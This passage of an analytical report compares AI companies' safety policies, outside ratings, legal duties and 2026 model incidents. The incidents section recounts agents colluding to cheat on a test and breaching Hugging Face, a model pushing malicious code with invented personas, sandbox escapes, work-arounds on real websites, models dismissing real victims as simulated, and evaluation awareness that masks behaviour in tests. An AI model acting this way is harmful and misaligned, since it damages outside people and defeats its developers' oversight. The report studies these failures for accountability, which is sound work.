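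Anthropic disclosed more as its stock market listing approached. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage in its filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the most important result under the policy appeared first in a filing for investors.

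Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy instead sets out work that the company plans to do:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems search for threats from both people and other AI systems
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies
- reports on the results, with review by at least one independent expert

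The duty to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, or if every such rival had strong safeguards. Anthropic can hardly claim the first with OpenAI so close. Its determination was also about its overall progress, not any released model. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, had said that the model did not seem to meet the threshold. Since the duty to delay depends on a "highly capable" model, Anthropic could argue that it does not apply yet.

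On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 policy was supposed to produce this kind of step, which could be costly for a newly listed company. But Amodei presented the company's recent measures as voluntary, and the pause does not cover research. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, so the policy does not govern when the pause will end.

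### Does a promise bind a company that can rewrite it?

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without the consent of anyone outside the company, so the policy does not bind it as a contract would. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

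The trust's power to elect most of the board should partly make up for this. But Anthropic adopted version 3.0 seven weeks before the trust's appointees first became a majority of the directors, and version 3.4 after they had lost that majority. The directors may have approved both versions unanimously, and the trustees may have supported them. Still, the safeguard was not fully working either time Anthropic changed its promise.

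Amodei makes a good case for flexibility. In 2023, Anthropic was writing rules for models that did little more than chat, and three years later its models were doing much of its research. Some of the original tests proved useless. A company that could never revise its rules would either follow bad ones or write rules too vague to matter. Governments also update safety regulations when they learn more.

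But regulators do not usually profit from relaxing their own rules. The best way to tell learning from retreat is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if its models had been nowhere near the limit. Anthropic would probably have replaced its outdated tests anyway, but it seems less likely to have rewritten its promise to pause. Mowshowitz expects that companies will generally change a threshold once a model technically crosses it. Anthropic provided a partial counterexample in November, when it admitted to meeting a threshold that it had narrowed only four months earlier. By then, however, the admission had much less serious consequences for the company than it might have had under the original policy.

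A promise that a company can revise still has some value, because it applies until the company changes it. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build better classifiers sooner. Marked-up copies of old versions let critics see what the company removed. At least 200 employees also see each risk report unredacted.

Anthropic could make the promise much stronger without giving up flexibility. It could let stricter rules take effect at once but require the trust's approval and several months' public notice for looser ones. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable if the trustees had to agree that an emergency existed.

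### What the law enforces

Published frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must publish any important change within 30 days, with their reasons, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage these risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

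In February 2026, Fortune reported an early accusation under the law. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, that it had found no evidence of this, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because the law holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, a company can benefit from unclear wording.

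SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, if the company explains the change. Companies can also choose which document the law covers. Anthropic complies through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin considers weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. The law's ban on misleading statements could still apply to Anthropic's risk reports, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. METR's criticism of the August report does not by itself show a violation.

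New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. Its fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union's rules are stronger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, companies may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and none of them can remove that condition. They still define what "acceptable" means, but European officials can challenge the definition. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

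## How do outside ratings compare the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in three of the main outside ratings of AI companies, and xAI scores poorly in every rating that includes it. But Anthropic got the best overall grade in the newest rating with only a C+.

### What the raters measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, is the newest and broadest of the ratings. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance and information sharing. The institute gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators, gathered by June 3 from company documents, outside safety tests, news reports and a 35-question survey. A company's overall score is the unweighted average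 of its six area scores, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks only at safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

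Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against the eight promises they had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The study was a one-off, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

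Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness rather than safety. It has 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the highest scores in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54. In the December 2025 edition, xAI scored 14, among the lowest results in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. xAI had disclosed nothing about its training data, the risks of its models or its steps to reduce them. Stanford University put the average for all 13 companies at 40, well below the year before.

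The table gives the scores from the other three ratings. The changes are relative to the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Change since December 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | White House promises, end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 33% | 83.3% |
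| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 16% | Did not sign |

Small changes in AI Safety Index scores mean little, partly because this year the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+.

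The changes at Meta and xAI are large enough to take seriously. Meta published a more detailed framework and ran more tests. xAI's score nearly halved. Reviewers saw no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, although it had answered earlier ones.

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and its scores had barely changed since. They are based on the companies' 2025 frameworks, including Anthropic's before it weakened its promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

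### Where the ratings agree

The ratings are most consistent at the top and bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three ratings in the table, and xAI comes last of the five companies in the two that cover it.

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only on the White House promises, where it leads by one question out of 30. Scorers could easily disagree by that much in good faith, since two of the researchers scored each company separately before comparing notes and their answers differed about a quarter of the time.

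The raters also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, whereas the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework commits more explicitly to working out how a catastrophe could happen, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts safety research and other work outside the framework, so both rankings could be right about what they measure.

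The ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index. Raters who share evidence or methods can also share mistakes, so agreement among these four ratings is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones would be.

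### Would different weights change the order?

Raters have to decide how much each part of a score should count, and SaferAI's top two places depend on that choice. It gives equal weight to four areas:

| Area | What the framework should explain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | What could go wrong | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 21% | 28% |
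| Risk treatment | Which safeguards the company will use | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 49% | 35% |

Safeguards and oversight do little good against a danger that nobody at the company has noticed. Someone who finds this persuasive might count the first two areas at 30% each and the others at 20%:

Anthropic: (0.3 × 26) + (0.3 × 21) + (0.2 × 41) + (0.2 × 49) = 32.1%

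OpenAI: (0.3 × 32) + (0.3 × 28) + (0.2 × 38) + (0.2 × 35) = 32.6%

OpenAI is now first. But someone who thinks good analysis is useless if nobody has the authority to act on it could reverse the weights, and Anthropic would then lead by 36.4% to 33.9%. Both choices are reasonable, so SaferAI's scores are not enough to determine which of the two companies has the better framework. Both score well above Meta and Google DeepMind, neither of which gets above 22% under either set of weights.

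Anthropic's lead in the AI Safety Index is much more robust. Anthropic scores highest in five of the six areas. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both companies have a C+, so its advantage there must be less than 0.4 points, the width of that grade. Even with a 0.4-point advantage, if the other five areas still counted equally, risk assessment would have to count for about 57% of the total, instead of a sixth, for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic. Such a heavy weighting would be hard to justify.

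One of the four indicators in the index's governance area is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic can therefore earn credit for its trust even if the trust has never changed a decision, so it would be circular to cite the company's overall score as proof that its structure works. Anthropic would still come first without the governance area, but its lead over OpenAI would fall from 0.38 to about 0.25.

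### What the ratings miss

Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework describes a process. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the process is good or whether the company follows it. Failures such as xAI's late model card for Grok 4 and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers therefore do not lower a score. A company with careful habits and few published documents could score lower than one that publishes good commitments and breaks them.

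The White House study has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even if the companies also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Companies that did not make images or audio automatically got credit on questions about labelling such content.

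Companies also have good reason to keep some information private. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but publishing all their security measures would help thieves. The companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments, apart from public reports on their models.

Surveys fill some of these gaps, but only for companies that answer. Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the latest AI Safety Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Meta and Google DeepMind disclosed unpublished details of their whistleblowing policies in their replies. A company that doesn't reply gets no credit for unpublished practices and also loses credit on a separate indicator for not replying. This seems harsh but reasonable, because a company that wants the public's trust can probably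 assign someone to answer 35 questions.

The Transparency Index also depends on companies' cooperation. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, but Stanford's team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling only to other businesses were considerably more open than those that also served consumers.

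Ratings also go out of date quickly. The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, before METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report, and before both companies announced pauses. The Transparency Index scored Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which the companies have since replaced.

Raters can avoid depending on documents by testing the models themselves. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is harder for a company to score well on this index by writing a good policy, but the index covers a much narrower subject than document-based ratings do.

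### The raters' ties and the companies' objections

The Future of Life Institute, which rates the companies, also campaigns on AI. It organised the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and endorsing that call is one of the 37 indicators in its index. A company that opposes the ban therefore loses credit for disagreeing with its rater. This probably has little effect on the ranking, because none of the five companies' leaders had signed the call.

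The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some are activists. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which employs Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any reviewer was unusually hard on one company.

The institute has financial ties to backers of two companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, though its largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Musk's gift evidently did not help xAI's grade. Tallinn's investment is a better reason for suspicion because Anthropic has ranked first. But Tallinn did not grade the companies, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first.

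The other raters also have ties to some of the companies they rate. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, then ranked it third of 12. The paper discloses SaferAI's help. Klyman, who contributed to the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

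Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that reports published that month by the institute and SaferAI had not taken all of its safety work into account. This is a fair objection to any rating based mainly on public information. The companies could largely address it by publishing more or by letting independent auditors see what they cannot publish.

A stronger objection is that SaferAI rewards precise promises, which expose a company to fines under California's SB 53. Stelling and colleagues answer that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. They are right, but the risk of fines means that a low score may reflect legal caution as much as careless engineering.

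SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop them. Companies could also object to this, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural for this reason. However, they calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practices already in any of the 12 companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored 34%, so it could raise its score by half without devising new practices.

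### Safer than rivals, or safe enough?

A company can rank first and still be dangerous, so it is useful that the AI Safety Index's reviewers graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve. For existential safety, they gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI each an F. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

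The overall average understates this problem. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets much of its D+ in existential safety, but telling the public about a danger does not make up for being unable to control it. The institute has no official pass mark, but if a B were good enough, Anthropic would be 0.34 points short overall and more than a full point short in existential safety, where a failure could be irreversible.

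One reviewer also accused companies of "safety-washing", meaning marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The existential safety grades give this some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the same one. Anthropic's lead comes from other areas. It might matter to a customer choosing between the two, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

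News coverage has sometimes shown the difference between the two questions. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first and that the industry was failing to deal with existential threats. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasted the ranking with a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack that killed around 120 children at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. The index's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, but gave the company a B- for current harms, the highest grade in that category.

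Rankings can also hide an industry-wide decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Meta and the three companies ranked above it had all retreated from their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade because its rivals' frameworks were worse.

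The top three companies' overall scores fell by less than 0.1 between December and July. Their models became much more capable over those months, and more capable models need stronger precautions. The gap between a company's precautions and the risks it creates may therefore grow even if its score stays the same.

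## Do the companies' models and operations behave more safely?

The available tests and incidents do not show that either Anthropic's or OpenAI's models behave more safely overall. Each company's models have done better on some tests, and in 2026 models from both companies attacked outside organisations during the companies' own testing. There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

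### Testing several companies' models the same way

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

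| Behaviour | Tester | Which models did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping to the developer's rules when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | Claude models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | OpenAI | Claude models made up less, but refused as many as 70% of questions |
| Not scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4, ahead of Opus 4 and o4-mini |
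| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | o3 and the Claude models, ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured, according to a summary of its results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The weaker OpenAI models were more willing to give detailed instructions for making drugs (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025), among other things. Both companies published results that favoured their rival, which makes them more believable. Models from the same company also differed a great deal, so the specific model would have been a better guide to safety than the company that made it.

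OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as an exact comparison. In one test, for example, it gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models. A prompt tuned to beat one model often works less well on another, so this test probably favoured Claude.

#### The British government's tests

Later comparisons came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four Anthropic and OpenAI models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and confirmed no attempts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models could tell tests from real use.

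AISI's most lopsided comparison came by accident from a July 2026 test of how well seven models could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, the model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The table combines figures from UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

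| Model | Runs | Runs with action against outsiders | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run were independent, chance would produce a gap this large against Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the task seemed impossible without going outside its limits. The gap would have widened if Mythos 5 got more than its share of those runs.

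AISI's follow-up supports the finding that Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, but not the claim that the problem is limited to Anthropic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less striking results.

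By September, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked outsiders at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. An AI system simulated the entire outside world in these tests, so nobody was at risk. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations. A ranking of the two companies based on the July test could therefore have been out of date within two months.

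### Companies' tests of their own models

Anthropic has published a large improvement on its own tests. In November 2026, it put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates:

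- Claude Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios
- Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%
- Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1%

It is reasonable to use such figures to compare one company's models on one test, and a fall from 39% to about 3% is too large to dismiss as noise. But comparing them with another company's figures would be a mistake, because the rate depends on how strongly the test tempts the model to misbehave, what tools the model has and what the grader counts as misbehaviour.

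Mythos 5's safety results varied widely with the test. It went beyond its limits in 21% of runs at AISI and 39% of scenarios in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. In a third test, which recreated a task with no solution inside the permitted limits, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The highest rate is nearly four times the lowest for the same model, so differences between companies' published rates may reflect their tests rather than their models.

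Companies also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviours it had missed. That was the right response, but a company that knows what its tests contain may fix the tested cases more thoroughly than the underlying problem.

#### When a model suspects a test

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions that the model may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is becoming very common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the model mentioned this possibility more often than other recent Claude models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

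An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. It might misbehave equally often whether or not it suspects anything. But it might also misbehave in 2% of the runs where it is suspicious and 27% of the others:

(0.96 × 2%) + (0.04 × 27%) = 3%

The published rate would be 3% either way. In ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, the true rate could be between 3% and 27%. Testers could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but these make up only 4% of the total, so there would be very few to examine. Some of them might also involve unstated suspicion, because a model does not always write down what influences it.

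XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In September, Anthropic had credited changes in training. It had some evidence for this, since adding more alignment exercises reduced one of the faults on a held-out test. AISI observed that the newer models more often said they were being tested. Both explanations could be partly right.

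A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, because it may treat harming a simulated victim as acceptable. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the task with no permitted solution, they took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often the models would harm real people.

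The excuse is weaker for Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the record of a real incident to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. That seems right, because a model that so readily concludes its victims are imaginary is dangerous for that reason alone.

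### The incidents of 2026

Four sets of incidents became public between July and October.

| What happened | Who noticed | Time until the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 13 days from the start; one day after OpenAI made the connection |
| Claude models attacked outside systems during security tests | Anthropic, while searching old records | About eight months in the slowest case |
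| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted outsiders during AISI's July test | AISI's security team | Seven days after discovery |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic | More than two months in the best-known case |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, running separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that around 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

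Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, called in law enforcement and announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened, but it disclosed the incident very quickly once it did.

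There were warning signs before the June 27 alert, which staff decided did not require stopping the tests. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents were leaving each other messages in May. On July 5, OpenAI took an internal service offline after finding that it had been compromised. It resumed security tests on July 7, and the activity that led to the breach began on July 8. The company accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

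Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model and imposed stricter controls on its systems, which it said slowed its research. It also promised to monitor agents' reasoning more closely and handle incidents more centrally. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI published its technical report within about five weeks.

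OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two people from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days on its premises, according to Redwood Research. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and took no payment. But their agreement covered only how the agents behaved, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They could therefore confirm what the models did but not whether the company was competently run, which matters more when comparing OpenAI with its rivals.

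#### Anthropic's security tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet although they had been told they were not. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

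Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic's first account was too favorable to its own product, though its correction was candid.

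A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when Anthropic was collecting records to show METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has since added monitors that can block dangerous actions as they happen and set stricter rules for testing partners. METR agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks. One type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

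#### AISI's test

The incident was partly a failure by AISI, which ran the test. In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, ended every run within an hour and published its report on August 4. It found no resulting harm in the outside world.

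Anthropic trained the model, so its conduct reflects on the company, which later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI was responsible for the open internet connection and the lack of live monitoring, and has since tightened internet access and monitoring. Anthropic's filters were off at AISI's request, so the episode provides little evidence about how safely Anthropic sells the model.

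#### Claude on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

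In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which the site marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay is more worrying than the tip, since a company that takes two months to detect and report a harmless mistake could take as long with a harmful one. OpenAI had a similar problem on federal websites in September and disclosed it before pausing training.

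#### Which company was more careless?

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds a case from Meta, where a testing error gave a model internet access and it exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the causes differed. OpenAI's models found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by mistake, and AISI connected its models on purpose. He said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

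OpenAI's mistake looks somewhat worse than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's staff had several warnings and restarted the tests just before the attack. Anthropic's problem went unnoticed for longer, and neither company's record supports a claim to be the careful one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the repetition across companies suggests a technical problem that is hard to fix, since the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour and still cannot.

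### Why incident counts mislead

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR took 24 of these from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, and companies supplied two anonymously. The public cases mostly show that Anthropic describes its models' misbehaviour in more detail than other companies do, so a simple count would make it look much worse than its rivals.

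The number that reaches the public depends on how often people use the models, how often they misbehave, how many cases the company catches and how many it discloses. Suppose two companies each run 10 million agent tasks, again with invented numbers. Company A's models cause 10 serious incidents. It catches 90% and publishes them all. Company B's cause 30, of which it catches 20% and publishes half:

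Company A: 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9

Company B: 30 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3

Company B appears three times as safe but is three times as dangerous. If Company A improved its monitoring, it would look even worse.

Anthropic found its fourth security incident when it searched more thoroughly on behalf of an outside investigator, so incident counts depend partly on how hard a company looks. The accounts described here mention no comparable incident at Google DeepMind or xAI. Their models could have behaved better, or the companies could have run fewer tests of this kind, or failed to find or publish what happened. A public register such as the AI Incident Database cannot correct for this, because it compiles cases that somebody has already reported.

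### What would make a comparison fair?

An independent tester would need to give every company's current models the same tasks, tools and instructions, with enough runs to separate real differences from luck. It should test the models both with and without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Those safeguards protect the public, but they may not be running when a company uses a model internally.

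AISI already does part of this work, but it gets access through voluntary agreements, as CTech notes, so a company that expected a bad result could refuse. AISI's published comparisons have also covered particular dangers, and often particular models, instead of regularly ranking the whole industry.

Evaluators also need access inside the companies, where the strongest models are first used. The closest attempt is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about monitoring. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

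Readers cannot use the report to determine which of the four companies is safest, because METR deliberately avoided inviting that comparison. Companies could also withdraw without any announcement and remove private information about themselves. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. These compromises were sensible for a first attempt, but an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill is poorly placed to rank that company last. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

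Common reporting rules would have to define an incident, set a reporting deadline and require companies to disclose how much activity they searched. Without that last figure, nobody can calculate an incident rate. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, but its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside it, so companies largely decided for themselves what to publish and when.

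*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. Companies could then no longer quietly withdraw, but their models could still recognise tests. To get around that problem, evaluators would need to examine random samples of each company's ordinary internal work, using the same definition of misbehaviour for every company. They could then estimate how often each company's models misbehave in real use and how many of those cases the company's own monitoring had caught.
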